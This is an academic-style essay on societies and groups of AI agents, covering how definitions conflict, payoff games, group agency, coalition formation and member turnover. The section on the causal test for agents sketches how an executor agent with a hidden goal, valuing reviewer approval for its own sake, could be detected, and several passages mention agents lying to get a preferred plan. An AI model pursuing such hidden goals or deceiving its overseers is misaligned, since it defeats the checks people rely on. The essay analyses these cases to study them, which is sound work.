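| Criterion | Lee and colleagues | Open, organised, persistent, situated | Horling and Lesser | Ruan, internet-wide society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
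| Members have their own goals | Required | Not mentioned | Expected | Typical, since users are separate |
| Shared rules | Required | Organised groups required | Required | Shared protocols, few institutions |
| Free entry and exit | Not required | Required | Required | Present |
| Agents make their own decisions | Required | Not mentioned | To varying degrees | Present |
| Size | Large | Some minimum | Not specified | Internet-wide |
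| Lasts as members change | Not required, though interaction must be sustained | Required | Required | Not mentioned |

### Where the definitions conflict

The two definitions conflict most over free entry and exit. Suppose 10,000 agents trade for their owners for years under enforced rules, on a platform that lets no agent join or leave. This system could meet all four of Lee and colleagues' requirements, but the other definition excludes it because it is not open. A permanent sensor network that any suitable agent can join or leave, with lasting roles and one common goal, is open, organised, persistent and situated. Lee and colleagues' definition excludes it because its members have no objectives of their own.

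In ordinary usage, a society doesn't have to be open to anyone who wants to join. An isolated village is a society even if nobody joins or leaves it by choice. But its members are born and die, and its customs outlast them, so a definition could still reasonably require that a society be able to survive the replacement of its members.

The internet-wide population Ruan discusses looks much like the scattered network that Lee and colleagues refuse to call a society. Whether it counts as one depends largely on how many rules a society needs. OpenClaw agents share protocols for communicating, but these do not settle disputes. Ruan calls the population a society but concludes that it is not yet a social system in the full sense used by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. For Parsons, a viable social system must secure resources, set and pursue collective goals, manage conflict among its members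 and preserve its values. The two positions are therefore closer than their terms suggest. Parsons's requirement of collective goals also complicates the view that a society, unlike a single agent, has no goal of its own.

A population without institutions can still develop some order. *A Society of Researchers* uses "swarm" for agents in a shared environment that has no institutions. It reports that swarms duplicate effort and tend to herd, but can also organise themselves in ways their designers did not intend. Anyone who defines a society by its rules has to decide whether rules that nobody set count. Horling and Lesser's survey allows for norms that emerge among the agents, so a network could begin as a swarm and acquire rules later.

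Researchers disagree over whether any society of AI agents exists. Horling and Lesser treat electronic marketplaces as ordinary examples, whereas Lee and colleagues hold that no valid society of AI agents has yet appeared. They point out that a simulation of 10,000 agents was large enough but gave its agents cooperative objectives, while experiments with competing sellers had separate objectives but often only two agents. They also object that public posts on Moltbook do not show how far its agents act on stable objectives or make their own decisions. This lack of evidence supports only the weaker claim that nobody has shown such a society to exist.

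Some recent work uses "society" to mean nearly the opposite. Ko and Jin (2026), in *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?*, imagine everyday objects that together notice patterns, make judgments and act, for instance when a teenager is bullied and depressed. Objects that pool their judgments to help one person are closer to a unified system. *A Society of Researchers* applies the word to a designed population whose institutions divide up a fixed budget, and acknowledges that this departs from the classical sense. The term "agent society" in a title therefore doesn't show whose goals the agents serve.

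### The objection that the difference is one of degree

Every property in the table comes in degrees. An agent can have more or less autonomy, a platform can have three rules or three hundred, and a population can grow by one member at a time. Lee and colleagues propose making the properties adjustable parameters in experiments. Autonomy, for instance, might depend on how many actions an agent may take or how often the platform audits it. They add that the settings affect each other, since very strict rules suppress autonomy. If an experimenter can turn a team into a society by gradually adjusting these settings, it is hard to see where a new kind of thing begins.

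Durfee and Rosenschein raised this difficulty in 1994 about the older contrast between distributed problem solving and systems of self-interested agents. They described a "slippery slope" on which agents share more and more of their goals or design, with no clear point where one kind of system becomes the other.

The best reply is that independent objectives change which theory applies. Durfee and Rosenschein illustrate this with two lines of research on how agents that each build part of a plan can arrive at a joint plan. Researchers in the first studied how efficiently the agents coordinate and what happens when messages are late or lost. Those in the second studied whether the method still works when agents lie to get a plan they prefer. An agent that shares the group's goal has no reason to lie this way, so the second question arises only when goals diverge. In general, a planner looks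 for the best joint policy, while a game theorist looks for a policy that each agent has reason to follow.

A small example tests both the reply and the objection. Suppose the household's agent and the firm's agent buy printer ink from the same sellers. After a purchase, each can write a report on the seller. Writing a report costs the agent's owner $1 in computing fees and saves the other owner $3, because the other agent can then avoid bad sellers. Each cell shows the household's gain in dollars first, then the firm's.

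| | Firm's agent writes | Firm's agent does not write |
|---|---|---|
| **Household's agent writes** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Household's agent does not write** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A single planner in charge of both agents would have them both write, for a total of $4. If the firm's agent writes, the household's agent gets $3 by not writing and $2 by writing. If the firm's agent does not write, the household's agent gets $0 by not writing and loses $1 by writing. The household's agent therefore does better by not writing in either case, and so does the firm's agent, so neither writes and both owners get nothing. Any planner who cared at all about the two owners would reject this outcome, because both do better when both agents write.

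The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. A message was enough to fix the coin game, but it will not improve this outcome, because both agents can already see the whole table. If both promise to write, each still gains $1 by breaking the promise.

When agents share a payoff, the best joint choice is always a Nash equilibrium. If one agent could do better by changing its action, the change would help them all, so the original choice would not have been the best. A planner for a unified system can rely on this, but when agents have their own payoffs, the best joint choice may not be an equilibrium.

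### How far goals have to diverge

A defender of the degree view can ask what happens when agents care partly about themselves and partly about the group. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, give a way to calculate this. They add to each player's payoff a fraction α of the group's total, and look for the smallest α at which the outcome with the highest total becomes a Nash equilibrium. In the ink example, an agent keeps writing if

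2 + 4α ≥ 3 + 2α,

which holds when α is at least 1/2. At α = 0.4, not writing is still worth more to it, by 3.8 to 3.6. At α = 0.6, writing is worth more, by 4.4 to 4.2. The agents' goals change gradually, but their behaviour switches at a single point.

For n agents, the threshold is c / (b(n − 1) − c), where c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to each of the others. With eleven agents in the ink example, it falls to 1/29 because each report helps ten others. Agents in a larger group can therefore need less concern for the common good, provided that one agent's help reaches everyone.

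Separate goals can also be harmless. Suppose two agents split the cost of an $18 delivery van equally, and one of them could use a $10 courier instead. That agent's half of the van costs $9, so it keeps sharing, which is also the cheapest arrangement overall. If the van costs $24, the agent's half is $12, so it switches to the courier and the total cost rises from $24 to $34. The agents have separate payoffs in both cases, but a planner trying to minimise the total cost would object only in the second.

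In other games, the outcome changes smoothly. Suppose two sellers' agents each choose how much to produce, with a price of 1 minus their total output and no production costs. If each cares only about its own profit, they produce 2/3 in total, although their combined profit is highest at 1/2. If each also gives combined profit a weight of α, the total falls to 2(1 + α)/(3 + 4α). This approaches 1/2 as α grows but never reaches it, which is why Apt and Schäfer assign games of this type an infinite selfishness level. At α = 1, the sellers already earn 98% of the maximum combined profit. Two sellers that act as one agent are a cartel, which would leave buyers worse off, so a platform may have good reason to keep its members' goals separate.

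The reply still holds after these cases, but in a narrower form. Game theory covers shared payoffs as well as separate ones, and the robots in the corridor were already playing a small game with a common goal. Planning for a unified system is a special case in which the best joint choice is sure to be stable. Outside that case, someone has to check how much harm the divergence does, which may range from none to enough to ruin the result.

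### What rules and membership add

The platform in the ink example could fine any agent that does not write a report. A fine above $1 makes writing the better choice whatever the other agent does. Both agents then behave as a single planner would want, although each still serves only its own owner. An observer could not tell them from a unified system until the platform dropped the fine or stopped detecting violations. The requirement of rules and governance matters here because the operator of a market usually has to change what the agents gain or lose, whereas the designer of a team can change the agents' instructions.

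Membership also matters, because the payoff table describes a single encounter. Suppose the two agents have a probability p of meeting again after each round, and each will stop writing for good if the other ever fails to write. An agent that keeps writing can expect 2 + 2p + 2p² + … = 2/(1 − p), while one that stops gets 3 now and nothing afterwards. Writing is therefore at least as good as stopping when p is 1/3 or more. An agent that can buy once and disappear has a p near zero, so letting agents leave freely can end cooperation even when their goals stay the same. Horling and Lesser describe a simulation by Sen in which self-interested agents delivered packages, and a population that included agents who returned favours outperformed a selfish one.

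So the older definitions were right to treat membership as important, even if a society does not need free entry. But the payoff argument needs only two agents, and Lee and colleagues deny that two agents can be a society. The argument separates unified systems from systems whose members have their own goals, so it groups a two-party labour negotiation with a market of thousands. To show that the market is a different kind of thing from the negotiation, Lee and colleagues rely on scale and complexity, and on the claim that large populations in sustained contact produce patterns that no study of the individual members would explain.

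## The view that a group can itself be an agent while its members change

On the third view of groups, a company that pursues the same contract for twenty years is an agent, even though its employees want salaries, promotions and shorter hours, and most of them eventually leave and are replaced. Philosophers who defend this view have to explain how a group can remain the same group through turnover, and how it can believe or want something that its members do not.

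### Aggregates and conglomerates

The philosopher Peter French, in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984), divides groups into two types. An aggregate becomes a different group whenever its membership changes. French's examples, as Pfeiffer (1990) reports them, include mobs, teenage gangs and a person's neighbours. Saying that a mob lynched a man means that the people on a specific list did it, and changing one name would make the claim about a different mob. A conglomerate, such as a business corporation, is an organisation whose identity does not consist simply in the identities of its members.

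An aggregate behaves like a mathematical set, which cannot gain or lose an element. Replacing Cal with Dee in {Ann, Ben, Cal} gives a different set, {Ann, Ben, Dee}. A conglomerate can change members, so describing it requires a function M(t) that gives the set of members at each time t. M(2006) and M(2026) may have nobody in common, even though both are sets of members of the same organisation.

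French attributes a corporation's decisions to its "corporate internal decision structure". This consists of a chart of posts and levels, and rules for when a decision by individuals counts as the corporation's. For example, a director's vote for a merger at a board meeting counts towards the corporation's decision, but arguing for the merger over dinner does not.

Franklin and Graesser describe scheduling agents that gather to arrange one meeting and then disperse. These agents are an aggregate in French's sense. The coding team is closer to a conglomerate, because if the company replaces the executor overnight, the planner sends the next task to whichever agent now has that role.

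Pfeiffer objects that the distinction is at best one of degree, and that classifying an actual group takes a further, pragmatic judgement. For example, French classes gangs as aggregates, but some have a name, ranks and a way to choose new leaders, and outlast their founders by decades, so they can look like conglomerates. Surviving turnover is also not enough to make something an agent. A traffic jam can last for hours while every car in it leaves and others arrive, but it does not make decisions.

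### How a group can hold a view of its own

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List defines an agent as something that has states representing how things are, states representing how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on those goals in light of how it represents the world. He builds on *Group Agency* (2011), written with Philip Pettit. List argues that biological, electronic and social "hardware" can all meet these conditions, and he describes group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware.

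Firms, courts and states can be group agents, but the pedestrians on a street are not. List also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need. The strikers and villagers act jointly, but he holds that the agents are still the individuals.

If a group adopts the majority view of its members on every question, its beliefs can be inconsistent even when each member's beliefs are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose a marketplace has a three-member dispute office, which gives a buyer a refund if and only if the goods were faulty and the buyer complained in time.

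| | Were the goods faulty? | Was the complaint in time? | Is a refund due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Member 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Member 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Member 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

If the office adopts all three majority views, it accepts both conditions for a refund but denies that a refund is due, so it could not explain its decision to the buyer.

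The office can avoid this by voting only on the two conditions and drawing the conclusion from them. It then orders a refund, although two of its three members think none is due. It can instead vote only on the refund, which it then refuses. To justify the refusal, it would have to find that the goods were sound or that the complaint was late, and a majority rejects each of those findings. With either method, the office's judgements can be consistent only if it goes against the majority on at least one question.

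Other voting methods also have this problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent judgements on linked questions like these if it accepts every consistent set of votes, gives all members equal influence and treats every question the same way.

Suppose the office votes on the conditions, and member 3 comes to agree with member 2 that the goods were faulty but the complaint was late. The members' opinions about the refund are still yes, no and no. But a majority now thinks the complaint was late, so the office refuses a refund it would have ordered before. The office's view about the refund is therefore not a function of its members' views on that question. It still depends on what the members think, but List points out that the dependence holds between whole sets of attitudes, not question by question.

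A group can even reach a conclusion that none of its members shares. If the rules add a third condition, that the buyer kept the receipt, and each member rejects a different one of the three, every condition passes by two votes to one. The office then orders a refund that every member thinks is not due.

The method also gives members a reason to vote dishonestly. In the original table, member 2 can block the refund by dishonestly voting that the goods were sound, because the first condition then fails by two votes to one.

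Groups often settle linked questions months apart, and their membership may change in between. The office might rule in January that a model of printer was faulty and in February that a complaint made within 30 days is in time. By March, when a buyer claims a refund, three new members may have replaced everyone who made those rulings. If the new members follow the rulings, they will order the refund even if all three would have decided both questions differently.

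### Adding up what the members want

A group agent also needs goals. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that under three conditions, a group's goals must be a weighted sum of its members' goals. The conditions concern lotteries, which are choices whose possible outcomes have known probabilities.

1. Each member ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the member's utilities for the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
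2. The group also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too.

The group's utility for an outcome o is then

U(o) = w₁u₁(o) + … + wₙuₙ(o) + k,

where uᵢ is the utility function of member i, wᵢ is a fixed weight and k is a constant. If the group also sides with any member whose preference no other member opposes, the weights can all be positive.

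In outline, the proof starts from the third condition, which implies that the group's valuation of a lottery can depend only on the list of expected utilities the lottery gives the members. A coin toss between two lotteries averages the members' expected utilities, and it must also average the group's. The only functions of the list that preserve averages are weighted sums plus a constant.

The theorem applies to a fixed set of members. Suppose A, B and C choose between X and Y, and their group gives all three the same weight.

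| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | 4 | 3 |
| **Total without A** | 1 | 3 |

The group prefers X by 4 to 3. When A leaves, it prefers Y by 3 to 1.

Turnover alone does not cause this reversal, because the totals stay the same if D replaces A and has the same values. But if A leaves without a replacement, changing the weights of B and C cannot restore X. C is indifferent and B prefers Y, so Y wins whenever B has any positive weight.

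The first result depended on how the members' utilities were scaled. Utilities of 0 and 4 would describe B's preferences just as well as 0 and 2, and with those numbers the full group prefers Y by 5 to 4. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, so the members have to agree on them in some other way, and B has a reason to exaggerate its preference for Y.

### One agent that changed its mind, or two groups

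We could say that one agent preferred X and then changed its mind, even though neither B nor C changed any preference and nobody learned anything new. If the group is only an aggregate in French's sense, there were two groups, one of A, B and C that preferred X and one of B and C that has always preferred Y.

The choice between these descriptions matters to anyone who relied on the first decision, such as a supplier who agreed to deliver X. If there is one agent, it made a promise and now wants to break it, but if there are two groups, the second can say it never promised anything.

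It also matters to B and C. Suppose the group starts with Y, and each switch reduces total value by 0.5. The full group switches to X, which is worth 1 more to it. If A leaves before X brings any benefit, B and C switch back. They have Y again, but the two switches have reduced total value by 1. A single agent that foresaw this would not have made the first switch.

A charter can prevent the reversal in several ways:

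- It can make a decision binding for a fixed term, so that X stands until the term ends.
- It can require every current member to favour a change. C is indifferent, so B alone cannot bring about the switch to Y.
- It can attach A's weight to a seat whose holder must represent the interests that A represented.

The first two rules have a drawback. Once A has left, no remaining member prefers X and one prefers Y, so a group that keeps X is not maximising any positively weighted sum of its present members' utilities. Defenders of the third view can cite this as a clear case of a group with a goal of its own. B could reasonably object that someone who has left still governs the group.

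B might still have agreed to the charter at the start. Before the members know who will leave, each gains from a rule that protects their projects after they go, and a supplier might deal only with a group that cannot reverse its commitments. But most charters can be amended, which limits the protection they give. If B and C can amend theirs by a simple vote, the decision for X is no more secure than it would be without a charter.

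Copying raises a problem for software teams that firms rarely face. Suppose an operator saves the coding team's roles, records and unfinished tasks, then starts two copies from the saved files. Each copy continues the original team equally well, but they are two separate teams and may soon disagree, so they can't both be identical to it. Unlike identity, continuity of roles and records can branch and come in degrees. In practice, it is more useful to decide which of the original team's commitments each copy inherits than whether it is the same team.

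### A causal test for agents

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test that could be applied to a group as well as to an individual. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions had different effects.

Their example is a mouse on a strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and tries to go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it goes the way it intends only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenters lower the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the same choice succeeds with probability 0.3. A mouse that learns of the change will start trying to go left.

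Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it would adapt when its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe got wider. A thermostat would not adapt either if its heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known this would happen. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when they include the process that created it.

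To separate ends from means, the experimenters next cut the link between the mouse's position and the cheese. The mouse no longer responds to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The procedure then assigns choices to the same agent if they serve the same end.

For the coding team, the test might start with an announcement that the company will release only code that runs on phones. If the planner, executor and reviewer all change how they work, their choices serve one goal and the procedure identifies them as a single agent. But this is weak evidence for the one-agent view, because the procedure also merges a human and a robot that share a utility function, a result Kenton and colleagues call incorrect. A defender of the one-agent view would have to argue that the merger is correct, which is harder when the members hold different information, as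 in the coin game.

The test is more useful for finding a hidden goal. Suppose the company stops using the reviewer's approval to decide what to release, and the executor knows this. The engineers then make the reviewer approve long functions instead of short ones. An executor that cares only about the product has no reason to react. If it starts writing long functions anyway, it values approval for its own sake and so has a goal of its own.

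Language-model agents are hard to classify under this definition. Kenton and colleagues generally do not count a trained policy as an agent once it is frozen, because it can no longer adapt. A language model's parameters are also fixed after training, but the model can respond to new information in its prompt. If nobody tells the coding agents about the new release rule, they will carry on as before, and only the larger system that includes their engineers will adapt.

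The market case can be tested with the two purchasing agents from the ink example, with each report now worth b dollars to the other owner instead of $3. A report costs $1, so it adds b − 1 dollars to the owners' combined gain. If the pair aimed at the combined gain, they would start writing reports once b rose above 1. In a single encounter, neither agent writes one, whether b is 0.5, 3 or 30. But each would start if the platform fined it $2 for not writing one. Each agent adapts to how its choice affects its own owner, but the pair does not adapt to how its choices affect both owners, so by this test there are two agents and no group agent.

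If the platform's managers impose the $2 fine whenever b is above 1 and remove it otherwise, they and the two agents together respond to b just as a single planner would. So the organisation that runs a market can be an agent even if the market itself is not.

The answer also depends on how much detail the model includes. In one method of training AI systems, an actor chooses actions using a critic's estimates of how much reward each will bring. The procedure finds two agents, because the actor aims to follow the estimates and the critic aims to make them accurate. In a model with fewer variables, the system appears as one agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. If they are right, calling a group an agent is compatible with calling its members agents.

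### Agents made of agents

Two lines of work in AI safety seek a general theory of agents that have other agents as parts. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that the mathematics for such a theory is missing. Game theory describes rivalry and cooperation among agents, but usually on a single level. Kulveit wants a theory that represents a company and its employees by the same type of object. It would allow the two levels to have different beliefs and one level to have goals about the other, such as a company wanting its employees to be more loyal.

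Richard Ngo's version, "coalitional agency", treats every agent as a coalition of smaller agents that compete and cooperate. Ngo thinks a weighted sum of the members' utilities is a poor model of such a coalition. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. A group that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities can never strictly prefer to share the cake, because either the sum is highest when one of them gets all of it, or every split gives the same sum.

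Ngo therefore suggests that the members bargain over a decision-making procedure and choose one that each member does best by following honestly. For example, when two people share a cake, one can cut it and the other choose first. Such a procedure is a kind of charter, and it can cover cases the members never foresaw. A drawback, Ngo acknowledges, is that a procedure may have no beliefs or goals of its own. The dispute office would have none if it adopted the majority view on every question. Ngo hopes that good enough procedures will produce something that works like beliefs and goals, but this is still a conjecture.

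Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove limits on when every member can gain from joining a group. They represent an agent by a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes the agent favours more. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that outcome's probability. In their main model, the group's probability for each outcome is the product of its members' probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight, rescaled so that the group's probabilities add up to 1.

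With only two outcomes, two members who assign them different probabilities can't both gain. The group's probability for the first outcome lies between theirs. The member with the lower probability gains only if that probability is above one half, and the member with the higher probability gains only if its own is below one half. Both conditions can't hold, because the lower probability would then have to exceed the higher one.

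With three outcomes, both members can gain. Suppose one member's probabilities for X, Y and Z are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90, and the other's are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. With equal weights, the group's probabilities are about 0.03, 0.03 and 0.94. Each member's expected utility, using natural logarithms, rises from −0.358 to −0.318, because combining their distributions makes the outcome they both favour more likely. If the group averaged the two distributions instead, each member's expected utility would fall to −0.445. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that under averaging, no member can gain unless another loses.

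This model describes the parts of a neural network at a single moment, so it does not cover cases where members leave. It also treats an agent's predictions as its preferences. That suits a system trained to predict text better than it suits a purchasing agent, which may expect a high price without wanting one.

### Whether group goals are only a way of speaking

A sceptic can grant all of this and still deny that groups literally have goals. On this view, "Microsoft intends to increase its profits" is shorthand for saying that its managers, directors or shareholders intend this. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account based on the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, in which individuals synchronise their intentions.

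List replies that social scientists cannot explain how some organised groups behave without treating them as agents. If we have to attribute a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property. We accept that gravity is real for the same reason. Economists model firms as rational agents, and List suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the model of a self-interested, rational agent better than any human being does. Disagreement inside a firm does not undermine the argument as long as treating the firm as an agent still explains its behaviour.

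The sceptic's simplest translation fails for the dispute office. The office can order a refund that no member thinks is due, so "the office judges that a refund is due" can't be shorthand for what its members judge about the refund. The sceptic can instead translate it into a longer statement about the members' votes on each condition and the rule for combining them. For an office of three, this longer translation fully explains the ruling.

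List's argument therefore depends on whether talk of group agents is indispensable or merely convenient, and changes in membership help to show which it is. Suppose a rival correctly predicts that a firm will cut its prices whenever a competitor enters the market, and the prediction still holds after every manager has been replaced by someone with different views. If we restate the prediction in terms of particular managers, we have to revise it with each appointment, and we miss what stayed the same. But if the firm's behaviour changes whenever a certain manager is away, "the firm wanted this" was shorthand for what that manager wanted.

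Stable behaviour despite changing membership is harder to interpret as evidence of group agency when the members are AI agents. If an operator replaces every member of a team with a new copy of the same language model, the team may behave as before only because the new members have the same dispositions as the old. To find out whether a goal belongs to the group, the operator would have to fill the same roles with different models and check whether the group still pursues it.

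## How agents join, leave and disperse, and what this does to a group

Groups differ in who decides which agents join and leave. When an operator puts new models into a team's roles to test whether the team keeps its goal, the operator decides. In a market, the agents or their owners decide. Groups also differ in what holds them together, which affects how much damage a departure does.

### Coalitions, teams and congregations

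Horling and Lesser distinguish several kinds of group partly by how they begin and end. A coalition forms for a particular purpose and breaks up when that purpose no longer exists, or when so many agents have left that the rest can't achieve it. For example, six agents might form a coalition to get a bulk discount on printer ink by pooling their orders. The coalition ends when the seller fills the order, or earlier if too few buyers remain to earn the discount.

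The members of a team share a goal and try to do what is best for the team, even when it is worse for them individually. If the executor leaves the coding team, for example, the planner and the reviewer both have a reason to find a replacement, because their goal is still to produce the software.

A congregation lasts much longer than a coalition and has no single goal. Agents join and leave it for their own benefit, and they usually join to find partners. Purchasing agents that keep returning to the same trading platform form a congregation. The congregation can lose any one of them without much harm, as long as enough remain to make the platform worth visiting.

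One group can contain another. The ink buyers may have met in a congregation, and one of them may be buying for a team. When the order arrives, their coalition disperses, but the congregation and the team continue.

### Leaving by choice and removal by an operator

An agent leaves by choice if it compares staying with going and decides to go. For example, a buyer might withdraw from a group order because it has found a cheaper seller. The other buyers can influence this choice by offering it a larger share of the group discount or by agreeing on a penalty for withdrawal. If the buyer's operator shuts it down, these incentives won't help, and the other buyers have to deal with the operator.

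The distinction is not very sharp, because a purchasing agent that leaves for a better price is doing what its owner sent it to do. The practical question is whether the group could have kept the agent by offering better terms.

Operators can do more to an agent than stop it:

- Stopping an agent deprives the group of anything that only this agent knew. The loss may be temporary, since an operator that saved the agent's records can restart it later.
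- Reassigning an agent moves its knowledge to another job. This is a problem if the agent has seen confidential bids and now works for a rival bidder.
- Copying an agent adds a member but no new information. If ten agents give each opinion equal weight and the operator copies one of them, that agent's opinion counts for 2/11, or 18%, when it used to count for 10%.

A system's designer has to decide how much of this to control. *A Landscape of Agent Systems for the Real World* (Dignum and Dignum, 2006) describes two extremes. At one, the developer has full control over how the agents work and can build the goals and rules of interaction into them. At the other, the agents may be unknown, and the developer controls only the environment where they meet. Dignum and Dignum call the strictest version of this second kind an electronic institution. They consider it suitable for open environments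 with untrustworthy agents because it permits only the actions that its rules allow. Between the extremes are agent organisations, where the developer defines roles and any agent with the right abilities can decide to take one.

Dignum and Dignum observe that specialised languages for agents work properly only if one group of designers controls all the agents, because a sender has to know how the receiver will interpret a message. With a standard interface, the sender needs to know less about the receiver, so designers can add or remove components while the system runs.

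### When agents choose groups by who is in them

Economists study voluntary membership with hedonic games, in which each agent ranks the groups it could belong to by who is in them, regardless of how the other agents are grouped. An outcome divides all the agents into groups, and an agent on its own counts as a group of one.

Suppose three purchasing agents can save money by sharing deliveries. Their savings depend on whom they share with.

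| | Saves $3 | Saves $2 | Saves $1 | Saves $0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | with 2 | with 3 | all three together | alone |
| **Agent 2** | with 3 | with 1 | all three together | alone |
| **Agent 3** | with 1 | with 2 | all three together | alone |

There are five ways to group them, and in each case some pair would do better by breaking away.

| Grouping | Pair that breaks it | Reason |
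|---|---|---|
| Each alone | Any pair | Both agents prefer company |
| All three together | Any pair | Both agents prefer a pair to a group of three |
| 1 with 2, 3 alone | 2 and 3 | 2 prefers 3 to 1, and 3 prefers 2 to being alone |
| 2 with 3, 1 alone | 1 and 3 | 3 prefers 1 to 2, and 1 prefers 3 to being alone |
| 1 with 3, 2 alone | 1 and 2 | 1 prefers 2 to 3, and 2 prefers 1 to being alone |

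The pairs therefore replace each other in a cycle. When 1 and 2 are together, 2 leaves to join 3, then 3 leaves 2 to join 1, and then 1 leaves 3 to join 2 again. This happens even though none of the agents is confused or badly informed. A planner who wanted the highest total saving could pick any pair, because each saves $5.

Letting the agents pay each other does not solve the problem. Any two agents can form a pair and divide $5, so a division is safe only if every two agents already have at least $5 between them. Adding up the three pairs counts each agent twice, so the three would need at least $7.50 in total, but no grouping produces more than $5. The agent left out can therefore always offer one member of the current pair more than it gets now.

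*Core in a Simple Coalition Formation Game* (Sönmez, Banerjee and Konishi, 2001) identifies a condition on agents' preferences that guarantees a stable grouping. Every subset of the agents must contain a group that all its members like at least as much as any other group they could form within that subset. The members of that group can then form it, since none of them would prefer another available group, and the remaining agents can repeat the process. The delivery example fails this condition because each agent's favourite partner prefers someone else.

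Stability also depends on whether agents can plan to leave together. A grouping is Nash-stable if no agent would gain by moving on its own, either into another existing group or into a group of one. The group of all three is Nash-stable because an agent that leaves without a partner saves nothing. A platform that stopped the agents from making private arrangements could therefore hold the three together, though they would save only $3 in total, compared with $5 for a pair.

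Recent work applies this theory to language-model agents. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes each agent partly by the model it runs on and bases a coalition's value on its members' capabilities. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tests a protocol in which each agent looks several steps ahead when comparing staying with leaving. In groups of 4, 8 and 16, agents using the protocol reached a Nash-stable grouping in 73.2% of cases, compared with 58.4% for agents using ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

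The same work proves that the protocol succeeds with probability at least 1 − nε − η, where n is the number of agents, ε is the chance that a single agent's reasoning goes wrong, and η is the chance that looking a few steps ahead misses something important about the agents' preferences. The guarantee weakens as groups grow. If ε is 2%, the nε term lowers it by 8 percentage points for four agents and by 32 for sixteen. Nash stability also considers only agents moving alone, so a stable grouping could still collapse if two agents agreed to leave together.

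### Buyers who move between coalitions

In a system with thousands of agents, few can compare all the groups they might join. *Coalition Formation for Large-Scale Electronic Markets* (Lerman and Shehory, 2000) studies buyers that don't make this comparison. Each buyer visits sellers at random. It joins a coalition by placing an order and leaves by withdrawing it. At the deadline, the seller fills the orders, and larger coalitions pay less per item.

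If the item costs $20 for a single buyer and the price falls by $1 for every additional member, up to six members, a buyer saves $1 in a pair and $5 in a full coalition. Lerman and Shehory's equations track the number of coalitions of each size as single buyers join at one rate and members leave at another. The important quantity is the leaving rate relative to the joining rate. Lerman and Shehory calculated the savings for the two lowest rates in the table below, and the other figures follow from their formula for the long-run mix of coalition sizes.

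| Relative leaving rate | Average saving per buyer |
|---|---|
| 0 | $2.00 |
| 0.000001 | $4.87 |
| 0.01 | $3.96 |
| 1 | $1.16 |
| 10 | $0.18 |

In Lerman and Shehory's market model, coalitions of buyers cannot merge, so they grow only when single buyers join. If nobody can leave a coalition, most buyers end up in groups of two or three, and soon no single buyers remain, so growth stops. If buyers occasionally leave, they can join other coalitions, and over time nearly everyone reaches a full one. If buyers leave too often, coalitions "evaporate" because they lose members faster than they gain them.

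The departures help even though the buyers in this model don't leave for anything better. They leave at the same rate whatever the size of their coalition. Lerman and Shehory suggest that a more realistic buyer would be less likely to leave a large coalition.

The lowest positive leaving rate in the table gives the highest final saving, but the market takes about a billion units of time to settle at that rate, compared with about 10 at the highest rate. One unit is roughly the time a buyer first takes to meet another. Since real orders have a deadline, a designer would do better with a higher leaving rate, even though the final saving is smaller. With a deadline of 60 units, a leaving rate of one in a million would produce almost no departures, so the result would be nearly the same as if leaving were banned.

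Unlike the three agents sharing deliveries, this market reaches a steady state. Buyers keep moving between coalitions, but the number of coalitions of each size stops changing.

### How one departure can disperse a group

A single departure can also do much more harm than one might expect. Suppose six buyers have formed a full coalition and pay $15 each. Five of them have no reason to leave, because buying elsewhere would cost them $15.50, $16.50, $17.50, $18.50 and $19.50. The sixth then finds an offer of $14 and withdraws.

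The price for the other five rises to $16. The buyer with the $15.50 alternative leaves, which raises the price to $17. The buyer with the $16.50 alternative then leaves, and so on until the last buyer faces a price of $20 and also goes elsewhere. The first buyer saved $1 by leaving, and the other five together pay $12.50 more than before.

If the cheapest alternative among the five had been $16.50 instead of $15.50, nobody else would have left. Yet that coalition would have looked the same as the actual one while all six members were present. The average alternative is a poor guide to whether a group will survive a departure, so one has to know what each remaining member could get elsewhere.

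The coalition could protect itself by charging a withdrawal fee of more than $1 or by making orders binding once six buyers have joined. Binding orders prevent the collapse but also stop the movement between coalitions that helped Lerman and Shehory's buyers. A sensible rule would let buyers move freely at first and make orders binding as the deadline approaches.

An orchestrator also disperses a group when it dismisses its subagents after collecting their reports. The subagents don't compare their options, so one departure doesn't lead to others, and a fee would be pointless. The orchestrator only has to make sure the reports contain everything it will need later.

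### What turnover does to an agreement

Some groups keep their size but change their members. The effect on what the group agrees can be calculated in a simple case.

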